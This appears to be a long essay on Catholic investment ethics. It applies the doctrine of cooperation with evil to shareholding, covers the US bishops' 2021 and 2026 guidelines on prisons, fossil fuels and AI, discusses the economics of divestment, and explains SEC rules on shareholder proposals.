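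The bishops' 2021 rules on particular products followed the doctrine's concern with closeness. They excluded any company directly involved in abortion, including any that made materials specifically for it. If a company had only a loose connection, such as a food-service firm that donates to Planned Parenthood, the largest abortion provider in the United States, the bishops recommended pressing it to stop. They excluded every manufacturer of contraceptives, however little it earned from them, but excluded sellers only if contraceptives brought in more than 10 percent of their revenue. Where no such rule applied and a small part of a company's business was objectionable, the bishops left investors to judge prudently whether the activity or the profit from it was morally significant or could cause scandal.

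The 2026 ban on companies that build or run private prisons resembles the older rule on abortion. A builder does not run the prison, but it supplies something that has no other use. News reports on the new text do not quote any passage on cooperation, so it is unclear whether the bishops have changed how they explain which companies to exclude, or how they would decide this for AI.

*Mensuram Bonam*, the 2022 guidance from the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, leaves more to the investor's judgment. It focuses on listed securities and mutual funds, and presents every investment as an expression of values. It recommends a process of reflection instead of a checklist, and remarks that there is "no investment algorithm for simulating human conscience". It groups an investor's options under three verbs: engage, enhance and exclude.

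*Mensuram Bonam* still lists 24 topics for investors to consider, from abortion to water, according to the USCCB's *Vatican bank head, experts promote faith-consistent investment funds*. FaithInvest's *Pontifical University releases paper on faith-consistent investing for Catholics* reports that violent video games are among the products to avoid. Grabowski finds that *Mensuram Bonam* covers the same ground as the 2021 guidelines but gives less specific criteria for deciding when to sell and when to engage. A treasurer who had only *Mensuram Bonam* would have to set a limit and defend it, rather than look up the 10 percent limit in the 2021 guidelines. This looseness has an advantage for AI, where revenue limits are so hard to apply, but it also means that two conscientious treasurers may reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

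In *Mensuram Bonam*, Mifsud (2023) describes the academy's text as non-binding. The conference's own guidelines are also non-binding for other Catholic bodies. Grabowski adds that neither document is itself an exercise of the church's teaching authority, although both apply authoritative teaching. A loyal Catholic could therefore argue that 10 percent is the wrong threshold, but could not use that argument to reject the church's teaching on contraception.

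### Does owning shares help a company do wrong?

Whether a shareholder cooperates at all is a question that comes before any threshold. An argument that the shareholder does can be set out in six lines:

1. The people who run a company sometimes use it to do wrong.
2. Anyone who knowingly helps others to do wrong cooperates with them.
3. Owning shares in a company helps the people who run it to do what they do.
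4. So a shareholder who knows about the wrong cooperates with it.
5. Cooperation that the helper does not intend needs a proportionate reason.
6. So a shareholder who knows about the wrong, and does not intend it, needs a proportionate reason to keep the shares.

Many people are excused because they do not act "knowingly". Someone with a retirement account in an index fund may own shares in five hundred companies and be unable to name thirty of them. Capizzi and colleagues recognise that investors may support a wrong unwittingly. But an institution with trustees and advisers can find out more than a private saver can, and it is not excused if it deliberately avoids finding out.

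The argument depends mostly on its third line, and there is a strong objection to that line. Suppose a diocese buys 1,000 shares at $100 each from another shareholder. The $100,000 goes to the seller, not to the company, which got its money when it first issued the shares, perhaps decades ago. If the diocese later sells, someone else will own the shares and the company will carry on as before. On this view, the diocese has helped the company no more than the buyer of a second-hand car helps the manufacturer.

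The objection applies to most of what church investors do, because most purchases of listed shares are trades between investors. But investors do supply capital when they buy newly issued shares or bonds, or put money into a fund that backs start-ups, so the objection does not apply in those cases. A stock-market debut can involve both kinds of purchase, since a company may sell new shares on the same day that its early backers sell old ones.

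Defenders of the argument reply that money is only one kind of help. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. An owner who routinely votes for directors responsible for a wrong supports them, regardless of who received the money for the shares. Grabowski treats handing one's votes to management as, in effect, a vote for the status quo. This is a good reply, but it makes shareholders responsible for how they vote, not for merely owning shares. A diocese that votes against the directors every year does not help them in this way.

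A further reply is that demand for a company's shares supports their price, and a high price makes it cheaper to raise money. To raise $1 billion at $100 a share, a company must issue 10 million new shares. At $80 it must issue 12.5 million, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. A high price also helps a company to pay staff in shares and buy competitors. One diocese hardly moves the price, and researchers disagree about whether even a large campaign of selling hurts a company. Still, to rule out cooperation, the objector has to show that the diocese contributes nothing. It is not enough that another buyer would have stepped in, because on Kaveny's account replaceable help is contingent cooperation, which is easier to justify than necessary help but still counts as cooperation.

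The owner also profits, and to many people this is the most obvious thing wrong with holding shares in a bad company. Capizzi and colleagues say, in their discussion of avoiding evil, that investors in a company that destroys human life for research are profiting from the evil. But profit is a poor reply to the objection, because a dividend shows that the diocese benefits from the company's wrongdoing, not that the diocese contributes to that wrongdoing.

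### Appropriation of evil

Kaveny proposed a separate category, appropriation of evil, for people who benefit in this way. They use the fruits or by-products of someone else's wrong for a purpose that may itself be good. For example, a researcher might use data from Nazi experiments. A woman might buy a dress that she has reason to believe is cheap because the manufacturer exploits poor children. A worker might accept a promotion that is open only because the employer unjustly dismissed a colleague. Kaveny calls appropriation the mirror image of cooperation because the wrongdoer's act helps the person who appropriates it, rather than the other way around.

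A sceptic can say the new category is unnecessary. If buying the dress encourages the manufacturer to make more, the shopper is cooperating with future exploitation, and the old tests apply. If using the benefit of wrongdoing encourages nobody, as when the Nazi doctors are long dead, it does no harm and there is nothing to object to.

Kaveny answers that this ignores how choices affect the person who makes them. She draws on virtue ethics, the approach to morality that centres on character, and on an old Catholic teaching that wrongdoers harm themselves more than anyone else. A treasurer whose pension plan relies on a chatbot company's dividends has a reason to believe the company's safety reports and dismiss its critics. This can happen even if the shareholding has no effect on the company. So even if the secondary-market objection defeats a charge of cooperation, it does not rule out appropriation.

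Appropriation is not always wrong, either. Another of Kaveny's examples is a wife who supports herself and five children on her husband's wages from a factory that makes nuclear weapons for use against civilian populations. Few people would tell her to refuse the money. Kaveny offered only the beginnings of criteria for such cases, and they have not been debated for nearly as long as the tests for cooperation. An investor can at least ask whether the wrong is still going on, how much of the income comes from it, and how badly the beneficiaries need the money. Some Islamic funds calculate the tainted part of their income and give it to charity. A diocese could do the same, but if 0.5 percent of a company's earnings came from a wrong, the diocese would give away only $100 of a $20,000 dividend. Donating so little might make it too easy to stop thinking about the company.

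### Four cases

Four imaginary companies show how the tests apply to AI. In some of these examples, the company only helps someone else do wrong, so a shareholder is two steps removed from it.

| Company | Who does the wrong | How close the company is | What it could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker that sells to everyone | Some of the people who use the chips | Remote | Refuse buyers it knows to be wrongdoers |
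| Cloud provider with one objectionable customer | The customer | Proximate | End the contract |
| Developer whose model a stranger misuses | The stranger | Remote, unless it ignored warnings | Add safeguards, block users |
| Firm whose main product is the objectionable use | The firm itself | It is the wrongdoer | Replace the product or close |

Hospitals, universities and banks use a chip maker's processors, and so does a website that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The chip maker does not intend the images, and it sold the processors to a distributor a year before the website made any. If the chip maker has few competitors, the website may not be able to run without its processors, which counts against the company. But the cooperation is remote and the processors do a great deal of good, so a diocese may own the shares. The answer would change if the chip maker's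 engineers knowingly tuned the hardware for the website, because their work would then be much closer to the wrongdoing.

**The cloud provider** rents computers to thousands of businesses and to one government agency, which uses them to track members of a religious minority. The agency brings in 0.5 percent of revenue, so a 10 percent threshold would miss it. But revenue measures how much the company gains from a wrong, not how grave the wrong is. The tracking is running on the provider's machines now, and the provider can stop its help at any time. Its help is contingent, since the agency could rent computers elsewhere.

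Capizzi and colleagues would allow an investor to hold a company that gets a tiny part of its revenue from wrongdoing, provided the investor presses the managers to stop it. A perfunctory letter would not be enough, and the investor would have to consider selling once the effort was clearly bound to fail. They set no time limit. The bishops accepted in 2021 that engagement may take years, and in this case the agency would keep tracking people during that time.

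Kaveny (2007) considered a similar problem about donations to Amnesty International, a human rights organisation whose policy on abortion conflicted with church teaching. She thought continued support was probably justified under the usual understanding of cooperation. It might not be justified for someone called to "prophetic witness", which means refusing every connection with a wrong, however slight. She also asked who would take up the cause of refugees and torture victims if every Catholic took that path. Her reasoning only partly supports the shareholder in the cloud provider. Unlike a donor, someone who buys second-hand shares doesn't give money directly to the organisation, but the shareholder mainly wants a return, whereas the donor wants to help prisoners.

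If a stranger uses an AI developer's voice model to imitate a grandson and cheat an old woman out of her savings, and the developer forbids fraud and did not know about this user, its shareholders are not responsible for the theft. But if the developer's staff had warned for months that fraudsters liked the model, and the managers put off an inexpensive check because it would slow down new sign-ups, the managers themselves did wrong by neglecting other people's safety. The shareholder is then one step away from the wrongdoing instead of two, so an investor needs to know what the managers knew and when. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download cannot block a bad user later, so most of its responsibility comes before release. Catholics who agree on the whole doctrine may still disagree about how much testing is enough, as engineers do.

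A fund manager buys 2 percent of a listed firm that earns nearly all its revenue from an app for making sexual images of real people without their consent. She finds the app distasteful but expects sales to grow. One could call this formal cooperation, since her profit depends on the wrong and she is counting on it. One could also say that she intends only the profit and would be just as happy if the firm sold something harmless. Scholars dispute how strictly to read Liguori on when one person shares another's intention. Charles Capps argues for a stringent reading, and *Shared Intention and Cooperation with Evil* (2018) is a reply to him.

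The fund manager is wrong to hold the company's shares for profit, whichever view is correct. Even if her cooperation is only material, she has no proportionate reason to hold them, because she can earn a return from thousands of other companies. Nearly all her profit from the shares comes from the company's wrongdoing, so this is also a clear case of appropriation. She could hold a few shares in order to oppose the managers, but she would be asking them to give up almost their whole business. Her clients are less directly involved, but those who learn of the holding should object or move their money elsewhere.

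Real companies can be harder to judge. *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms* (Pan, 2026) reports that at least six Catholic-branded funds hold shares in Palantir, a software company that advertises an "AI-powered kill chain". The church allows nations to defend themselves, so Catholics may disagree about whether Palantir is supplying legitimate armies or profiting from unjust killing.

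### Disagreement among Catholics

Much of the disagreement is about which wrongs deserve this scrutiny. Rubio (2017) observes in *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* that liberal and conservative Christians both worry about cooperation but differ over which issues matter and when involvement becomes a problem. One trustee may want to sell shares in a drug company over abortion but see no problem with a warehouse company that uses software to drive its workers to exhaustion, while another may have the opposite view. Both can use the same tests correctly, because the tests apply only after someone has identified a wrong and judged how grave it is.

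Rubio wants to keep the handbook authors' tolerance for material cooperation, since people have conflicting responsibilities and cannot withdraw from everything. She would balance it with the work of womanist theologians, who write from the experience of Black women and call on Christians to take concrete steps to reduce the suffering of vulnerable people. An investor would therefore still have obligations after finding a shareholding permissible. A diocese that keeps its shares in the cloud provider would owe something to the people the agency is tracking, such as help for those who flee.

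Some of the harms that worry the bishops have no single wrongdoer. If a thousand companies each replace a few clerks with software, each may treat its own staff decently while a town loses most of its office jobs. Kaveny later argued that the idea of cooperation with evil was not enough to deal with "systemic structures of complicity", such as shopping at a store that stocks some sweatshop goods, and Cahill, Coleman and Fullam took up her challenge in the Jesuit magazine *America*. Index funds raise the same problem because a saver owns a tiny share of all thousand companies without noticeably helping any of them. A treasurer who tested each company separately could approve them all without considering their combined effect on the town.

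## Refusing to invest: prisons, weapons, fossil fuels and speculative assets

The bishops refuse to own companies involved in certain activities. A treasurer can weigh degrees of cooperation one company at a time, but a fund manager choosing among several thousand needs a rule like this.

### The parts of an exclusion rule

An exclusion rule names an activity and the kind of involvement in it that disqualifies a company. "No tobacco" is too vague for a manager to apply, because farmers, cigarette manufacturers, filter makers and supermarkets all earn money from tobacco. Many rules also set a revenue threshold, the share of sales above which the investor refuses the company. For example, a company that earns $150 million of its $20 billion in sales from land mines gets 0.75 percent of its revenue from them. It would be allowed under a 5 percent threshold but excluded under a rule against any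 revenue from land mines.

After a merger, a company that runs prisons can pass a revenue test without closing any of them. If a services group with $50 billion in sales buys a prison operator with $2.5 billion in sales, prisons make up 4.8 percent of the combined company's sales, which is below a 5 percent threshold.

The investor must also decide what to do with shares already held. A rule can forbid only new purchases, require an immediate sale, or give the manager a year or so to sell, to avoid selling at a bad moment. An investor in a pooled fund can't sell a single company's shares, so it must either persuade the fund's manager to sell them or leave the fund. It is unclear which of these rules the bishops chose for the companies they newly excluded in 2026.

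### What the conference refused and what it tried to change in 2021

According to the National Catholic Reporter, the bishops' general standard in 2021 was to avoid companies that earned "a significant amount of revenue from immoral activities". They were stricter about weapons that conflict with the church's teaching on war, and would not invest in a company that earned any revenue from them. Their examples included land mines, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear weapons meant for a first strike.

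Most of these weapons kill civilians and soldiers alike. A rifle or a fighter aircraft can serve in a just defence, so the rule did not exclude a company just for making them. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify, because a country may be able to use the same missile to strike first or to deter an attack. The rule depended on the kind of weapon, so it did not clearly cover AI software that picks targets for ordinary bombs.

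The table shows how the bishops divided the main subjects between exclusion and engagement in 2021.

| Subject | Companies the conference would not own | What it would press companies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Those directly involved in abortion, euthanasia, assisted suicide, in vitro fertilisation, cloning, contraceptives or embryo-destroying research | Sell life-sustaining drugs and vaccines at affordable prices |
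| Sexuality and the body | Those involved in pornography or in medical treatment to change a person's sex | Support the church's understanding of marriage |
| War | Makers of the forbidden weapons | |
| Human rights | | Act against trafficking, discrimination and hate speech, and protect privacy |
| Environment | | Cut emissions, protect nature and water supplies |
| Work and finance | | Improve labour standards, lend responsibly, support affordable housing |

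Apart from weapons, all these exclusions concerned the beginning and end of life, sexuality or the body. The bishops dealt with harm to workers, minorities and nature through engagement. One defense of this division is that the church considers abortion wrong in all circumstances, so a shareholder can only ask an abortion provider to stop. Employing people and producing energy are good or bad depending on how a company does them, so a shareholder has something to discuss with the company.

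This explanation does not fit human trafficking, which is also always wrong but was on the engagement list. That is probably because no listed company openly trades in people. Trafficking turns up among a company's suppliers, and shareholders can press managers to look for it there.

### Private prisons and immigrant detention

In 2026 the bishops extended their exclusions to companies that "build or administer" private prisons and detention centres, whether these hold convicted criminals or migrants, as Hale reports. The church does not teach that imprisonment is always wrong, so the bishops must have based the ban on how this industry works.

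The bishops had already criticised immigrant detention in November 2025, when they approved a "special message" on immigration, a form of statement they had last used in 2013. Deseret News (2025) gives the vote as 216 to five, with three abstentions. The bishops accepted that nations need to "regulate their borders" but opposed indiscriminate mass deportation. They also raised concerns about conditions in detention centres, including detainees' lack of access to pastoral care.

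The dispute grew in 2026 when details emerged of the Trump administration's plan to double federal detention capacity. According to the USCCB's *The Thought of Holding Thousands of Families in Massive Warehouses*, the plan would cost an estimated $38.3 billion, nearly fifty times the immigration courts' yearly budget. The plan included eight "mega-centers," each holding 7,000 to 10,000 people. Bishop Brendan Cahill, chair of the conference's Committee on Migration, objected to the plan's scale, the detention of families and the government's record on mass detention.

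A supporter of the plan could reply that the government cannot remove people who have no right to stay if it has nowhere to hold them, and that new buildings may be less crowded than old ones. Cahill doesn't fully answer this, because someone could share all his objections and still want some detention. But he also said that the private prison industry "stands to gain the most" from the expansion, and anyone who invests in the industry would share in that gain.

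Christian Brothers Investment Services (CBIS) decided to exclude the prison industry from its investments a few months before the bishops voted. CBIS (2026) announced on 2 July that it had sold its shares in CoreCivic and GEO Group, the two large listed American prison operators. According to La Salle, the website of the religious order that founded the firm, the decision took effect on 30 June. CBIS, which managed $12.4 billion in March 2026, had held the shares in its small-company fund and its Magnus funds.

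CBIS had been engaging both companies since 2019, seeking better safety, health care and living conditions for the people they held. It reports that CoreCivic completed human rights assessments at detention facilities, and that GEO Group adopted a human rights policy and trained its staff on it. These results are modest. They may lead to better treatment, but CBIS does not report that detainees became safer or received medical care sooner.

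CBIS said it left because immigration detention had become more important to the companies' growth and because the federal government had weakened the offices that reviewed complaints, medical failures and deaths in custody. The second reason matters particularly to investors who rely on engagement, because shareholders can't inspect a detention centre themselves and need someone independent to tell them whether managers are keeping their promises. Jeffrey McCroy, the firm's chief executive, called the result "an accountability gap we can no longer responsibly overlook". He also said CBIS supported investors who chose to keep engaging the companies.

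CBIS's rule differs from the bishops' in excluding companies whose "primary business" is owning, operating or managing private prisons or detention facilities. A construction company that builds one detention centre among hundreds of schools and offices passes that test, but would fail the bishops' test if they apply "build" literally. A landlord that owns prisons and leases them to an operator fails the CBIS test, but the bishops' wording may not cover it because the landlord neither builds nor administers the prisons. It is also unclear whether a detention centre counts as "private" when the government buys a warehouse for it and pays a company to run it.

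Hale writes that the conference has "pulled its money out" of prison companies, and Hertzler-McCain's headline says the bishops voted to "divest". These phrases don't prove that the conference owned shares in them in November 2026, since people often use "divest" for any decision to rule out an industry. CBIS's Catholic clients did have money in the industry until that summer.

### Cryptocurrency and prediction markets

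The bishops also addressed cryptocurrency and prediction markets in 2026, according to Christian. It is unclear whether they ban these investments or only advise caution, what reasons they give, and whether the conference ever held any. Catholic Culture's heading, "emerging financial risks", suggests that the bishops were worried about losing the church's money as well as about the morality of the products.

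Losing money is a moral matter for the trustees of a charity. Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, pays no interest or dividends, so its owner profits only by selling it for more than they paid. In 2022 its price fell by about 64 percent. If the conference had put the $15 million it needed in 2025 into bitcoin, a fall of that size would have left it with $5.4 million.

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys at 40 cents gains 60 cents if the candidate wins and loses 40 cents if not. If the true chance is 40 percent, the buyer can expect to break even before fees and lose money after them. One trader's gain is another's loss, whereas all the shareholders in a business can gain if it does well.

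The Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its beliefs, accepts gambling unless it deprives people of what they need or becomes an addiction. A charity that bet money meant for refugees on an election would have trouble justifying it by that standard. Betting markets on wars or deaths raise a further objection, because traders profit from other people's suffering and may know something the public does not. Some of these markets produce useful forecasts, as their defenders argue, but that does not give a church a reason to bet in them.

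Few Catholic treasurers are likely to buy such contracts directly, but they are much more likely to own shares in companies that sell them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, joined the S&P 500 index of large American companies in May 2025, and Robinhood, a broker that offers cryptocurrency and contracts on events, joined that September. Anyone with an ordinary S&P 500 fund therefore owns part of both. If the 2026 provisions cover only the assets themselves, they will change little in most Catholic portfolios.

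### Fossil fuels

In 2021 the bishops chose engagement on climate change, as they did for other environmental problems. In a footnote quoted by the National Catholic Reporter, they also suggested that investors consider "evaluating progressive disinvestment from the fossil-fuel sector". An investor who studied a gradual sale and decided against it would still be following this advice.

Robert McElroy, then bishop of San Diego, thanked the committee for the footnote but thought the bishops would need "an absolute prohibition on fossil fuels" if they were to "give witness to where the world needs to move". His argument was about the example the church would set, not about depriving oil companies of money by selling their shares.

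An absolute ban would still have to define which companies it covers. It would surely include those that drill for oil or mine coal. Pipeline companies, power companies that burn gas and airlines also depend on fossil fuels, and a rule that excluded all of them would affect much of the economy. Opponents of a ban can also point out that poor people need affordable energy, and that an oil company's owners can press it to stop leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, while the world still uses its products. But asking a company to reduce leaks does not resolve the disagreement if it plans to expand production for decades.

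The Vatican's guidance for investors, *Mensuram Bonam*, gives McElroy some support. It includes climate change and mining among its environmental concerns, according to InvestmentNews' *Vatican report on faith-based investing crosses into ESG territory*. The bishops drew on the guidance in 2026, but because it leaves the choice of method to the investor, they could do so without banning oil companies.

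The bishops do not seem to have banned fossil fuel investments. According to Fraga's headline, the 2026 guidelines "consider" the environment, while Catholic Culture's list of new provisions includes prisons and AI but nothing on fossil fuels. The bishops may have changed the environmental language in smaller ways, and it is unclear whether they kept the 2021 footnote.

### Why prisons, and not oil or AI?

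The prison rule is much easier to apply because investors can quickly identify the main operators, whereas most of the economy uses oil and nearly every large company uses AI. The bishops had also voted almost unanimously on immigration a year earlier, and CBIS had tried engaging with the two main prison companies and given up. Investors have been engaging with AI developers for a much shorter time, and CBIS still prefers to use its influence as a shareholder in its work on AI.

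A less flattering explanation is also possible, which is that excluding prisons costs almost nothing. If CoreCivic and GEO Group were together worth $5 billion in an American stock market worth $70 trillion, a $10 million church fund that held the whole market would have about $700 in them. If both companies then doubled in value, a fund of the same size that excluded them would miss a gain of about $700.

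Excluding oil companies is more expensive. Energy companies made up about 2.7 percent of the S&P 500 at the start of 2022, and that year they returned about 66 percent while the index lost 18 percent. Without them, the $10 million fund would have ended the year more than $200,000 worse off. In many other years of the past decade, excluding them would have saved money because energy shares did badly. Excluding the largest technology companies would be even riskier.

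The doctrine of cooperation allows investors to consider the cost of divesting, so the bishops could treat prisons and oil differently without being inconsistent. But that cost isn't evidence that oil companies or AI developers do less harm. If the conference keeps those shares because selling would be expensive, it owes the people harmed by the companies a more serious effort to change how the companies behave.

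### How much exclusion raises a company's costs

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen tested the common assumption that selling a company's shares deprives it of money. They began with the standard model of investing, in which people dislike risk and reduce it by spreading their money widely.

When some investors refuse a company's shares, the others have to hold more of them than they otherwise would. Their portfolios become less balanced, so they buy the extra shares only at a lower price that promises a higher return. For the company, this means a higher cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer people who provide it with money. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market, a simplified form of the result is:

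Δ = P × s × c / (1 − c) × (1 − ρ²)

- Δ is the rise in the shunned companies' yearly cost of capital.
- P is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with safe government bonds.
- s is the shunned companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- c is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse the shares. The term c / (1 − c) measures how much more of the shunned shares everyone else must hold. If half the money refuses them, the other half has to hold twice its normal amount, an increase of 100 percent, and the term equals 1.
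- ρ is the correlation between the shunned shares and the rest of the market. If they always move together, ρ is 1 and the last term is zero, because investors can swap one kind of share for the other without taking more risk.

Nobody has a reliable figure for Catholic investors' share of the market. If CBIS put everything it manages into American shares, it would own less than 0.02 percent of them. In the following example, Catholic institutions own 0.5 percent, or $350 billion, and all of them exclude the same companies. Both assumptions are generous. P is 6 percent, and the other inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

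| Companies excluded | s | ρ | Rise in cost of capital, in percentage points | Extra yearly cost of raising $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prison operators | 0.007% | 0.5 | 0.000002 | $16 |
| Oil and gas companies | 4% | 0.6 | 0.0008 | $7,700 |
| Largest technology companies | 30% | 0.9 | 0.0017 | $17,000 |

For oil, the calculation is 0.06 × 0.04 × (0.005 / 0.995) × (1 − 0.36), which gives 0.0000077, or $7,700 on $1 billion. No oil company would cancel a project over that amount. The simplified formula leaves out the higher volatility of prison shares. If they were three times as volatile as the market, the effect would be nine times as large, but the extra cost would still be only about $140 a year.

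The effect grows quickly once most investors take part. If investors holding half of all invested money refused to buy oil shares, oil companies' cost of capital would rise by about 0.15 percentage points on these assumptions. To raise it by a full point, investors holding about 87 percent of the money would have to refuse. Catholic investors can't reach these levels alone, so their exclusions would matter financially only as a small part of a very large movement.

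### The evidence on divestment

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at how share prices changed when companies joined or left the FTSE4Good USA index, a list of American companies that meet certain social standards. Funds that follow the index buy shares in companies that join and sell shares in those that leave. If exclusion raised the cost of capital much, prices should have moved noticeably, but the economists found no detectable effect.

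*The Price of Sin* (2009), by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, found instead that shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies returned roughly 3 percent a year more than shares in similar companies in other industries over several decades. Pension funds and other institutions under social pressure held fewer of these "sin" shares, which fits the theory that shunned companies have to offer investors higher returns. Investors may also have wanted higher returns because tobacco companies faced huge lawsuits. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in 2017 that the companies' high profits and cautious investment explain the extra return.

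The campaign against apartheid is the most famous case of divestment. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the share prices of companies with business in South Africa and found little sign that the boycott had hurt them. Prices could have fallen gradually as investors came to expect the boycott, which would make its effect hard to see around particular announcements. The campaign may also have helped persuade governments to impose sanctions, and share prices would be a poor measure of that political effect.

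Lenders seem to have more power than shareholders. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that had adopted policies against lending to coal companies. Companies that depended on those banks borrowed less and became more likely to close coal plants. A company that loses its bank may find few others willing to lend, whereas a listed share has millions of possible buyers.

Private prisons are a less encouraging example. In 2019 several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, said they would stop financing the industry. In 2021 CoreCivic had to pay 8.25 percent interest on new notes. The banks' withdrawal may have contributed to that rate, but President Biden had also just ordered the Justice Department not to renew its private prison contracts, which gave any lender reason to worry. Detention grew again under the next administration, which wanted more places to hold migrants.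 Financial pressure made little difference because the federal government, the industry's main customer, was willing to spend billions.

Excluding heavy polluters could even do harm if it succeeds in raising their cost of capital. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that such companies tended to pollute more when that cost rose. A company short of money may keep its old plant running because it can't afford a cleaner one. This is a stronger objection to excluding a steelmaker, which could make steel more cleanly, than to excluding a company whose only business is coal.

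### Exclusion as witness

Most of this evidence does not undermine McElroy's argument, because he did not claim that a ban would raise oil companies' costs. In Christian usage, witness means showing through one's conduct what one believes is right. A person who refuses to lie for an employer does not first have to prove that the refusal will hurt the company.

If the conference had owned prison shares when Cahill named the industry as the chief beneficiary of the detention plan, a critic could have replied that the bishops were benefiting too. Refusing the shares prevents that reply. The conference's influence comes mostly from teaching, so this is a better reason for exclusion than any financial effect.

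But others can learn from a sale only if they hear about it. CBIS named the two companies it divested from and explained why, so their managers, other investors and the public could examine its reasons. The bishops' vote also attracted attention, and Hertzler-McCain's headline put prisons ahead of AI. The conference would make its position even clearer by publishing the names of the companies it excludes.

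A refusal that costs the investor $700 is also weak evidence of conviction. Observers reasonably take more notice when an institution gives up something it would like to keep, although the cost does not determine whether the refusal is right.

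## Using share ownership to change companies

The bishops do not seem to have excluded AI developers, so a Catholic investor who objects to a developer's conduct will mostly have to rely on engagement. InfoVaticana reported that Archbishop Fabre called engagement an important strategy.

### From a letter to a shareholder proposal

Engagement normally starts with a letter asking a company to change something. The best company to write to is sometimes a customer of the one doing the harm. CBIS's *Impact and Justice Quarterly Review* (2026) describes how CBIS sought better conditions for some 1.5 million sugar-cane workers in the Indian state of Maharashtra by approaching six food and drink companies that buy Indian sugar, including Nestlé and Coca-Cola. An investor worried about AI in medicine could likewise approach a hospital chain, which decides how its doctors use the software, instead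 of the small firm that wrote it.

The request has to be specific enough for the investor to check the company's answer. Raymond Burnell, who works on engagement at CBIS, says the firm wants humans to make the final decisions that affect people's lives, and wants AI systems that someone can audit and correct. CBIS asks companies to put these safeguards in place, demonstrate them and publish the results.

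Suppose a health insurer says that its staff review every claim its software refuses. An investor can ask for the numbers. If the software refused 200,000 claims last year and the staff confirmed 199,000 of those refusals, the reviewers overruled it only 0.5 percent of the time. If patients then appealed 2,000 of the confirmed refusals and won 1,200 of the appeals, the reviewers were missing a lot of mistakes. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the software was not necessarily wrong 60 percent of the time, but the insurer would still need to explain the successful appeals.

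A company can easily ignore one small investor. Julie Tanner of CBIS recalls that most technology companies were reluctant to talk when the firm first raised child exploitation in 2017, because only a few investors were asking. Religious investors have long dealt with this problem by acting together, mainly through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition that dates from the early 1970s. CBIS set up an ICCR working group on child safety and technology that now has about 35 member organisations.

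If talks fail, the investor can file a shareholder proposal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires companies to print qualifying proposals in the documents they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. In its 2020 amendments to the rule, the SEC set three ways to qualify:

| Value of shares held | Minimum time held |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | Three years |
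| $15,000 | Two years |
| $25,000 | One year |

Investors cannot add their holdings together to reach these amounts. A convent that bought $12,000 of a company's shares two years ago must wait another year to file, even if another convent owns the same amount. A diocese that invests through an index fund cannot file, because the fund owns the shares. Someone who buys shares in a newly listed AI developer must wait at least a year, or three years if the holding is small.

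The proposal and its supporting statement may not exceed 500 words, and the investor must offer to meet the company within a few weeks of filing. Many proposals never reach a vote because the company agrees to part of the request and the investor withdraws the proposal. The threat of a vote is therefore useful even to an investor who expects to lose. Most proposals are only requests, so a board can usually refuse to write a report on AI without breaking the law, even if a majority votes for one. However, board members who refuse may lose votes when they next stand for election.

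### Keeping a proposal off the ballot

The SEC's rule lets companies leave out a proposal on several grounds. The most important for AI is "ordinary business", which covers day-to-day management matters. A company can't use it against a proposal that raises a significant policy issue and does not try to micromanage. In January 2024 the SEC's staff refused to let Apple and Disney use this ground to exclude AI proposals submitted by the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions.

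Guidance from 2021 then required only that an issue be significant to society. In February 2025 the staff withdrew that guidance and went back to asking whether the issue was significant to the particular company. The change makes little difference at a leading AI developer, where almost any serious question about AI concerns the main business. It makes more difference at a supermarket chain that uses AI to schedule its workers, because the chain can say that scheduling is routine.

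A larger change followed that November. Companies that wanted to leave out a proposal had traditionally asked the SEC's staff to confirm that it would not object. The staff announced that it would stop judging almost all such requests for the season running to 30 September 2026. A company still had to give notice and its reasons. If it stated that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, the staff would reply that it did not object, without checking whether the company was right.

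The staff had left the decision mostly to the company, which normally opposes the proposal. Investors could still sue, but a lawsuit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which makes little sense for a convent with $12,000 of shares. Companies also had reasons for restraint, since a large pension fund could afford a lawsuit and angry shareholders could vote against directors.

The staff kept one exception, for companies claiming that a proposal was improper under the law of their home state. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested in October 2025 that shareholders might have no right under Delaware law to put non-binding requests to a vote. If Delaware's courts agreed, the many large American companies incorporated there could exclude most of the proposals that religious investors file.

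In January 2026, SEC staff also stopped accepting voluntary notices on the agency's public filing system from investors with less than $5 million of a company's shares. These investors had used the notices to urge other shareholders to vote a particular way. A 2025 Texas law lets some companies incorporated there require investors to hold $1 million or 3 percent of their shares before filing a proposal. GreenMoney's *Faith-based Investors and Institutional Shareholders push back on ESG* reports that ICCR's members are resisting the SEC's new approach and that the coalition is pressing companies to adopt guardrails for AI.

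These rules have defenders. Every proposal costs the company money to answer, and an investor with $2,000 at stake bears almost none of that cost. Some proposals repeat demands that shareholders have rejected many times. But the resubmission rules already deal with repetition. A company can exclude a proposal on much the same subject as one that shareholders voted on in the past three years if the latest vote was too low:

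- under 5 percent, if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years
- under 15 percent, if they have voted on it twice
- under 25 percent, if they have voted on it three or more times

### What Catholic investors have asked of technology companies

In 2025 CBIS was discussing AI with Samsung, Microsoft, Alphabet, Qualcomm and Meta. It worked mainly through a coalition on ethical AI organised by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental records. When asked for successes, Burnell said that Samsung had created an AI strategy team at the coalition's urging, and that the team was looking at how to assess AI's effects on human rights. He also mentioned Microsoft's second report on how it governs AI.

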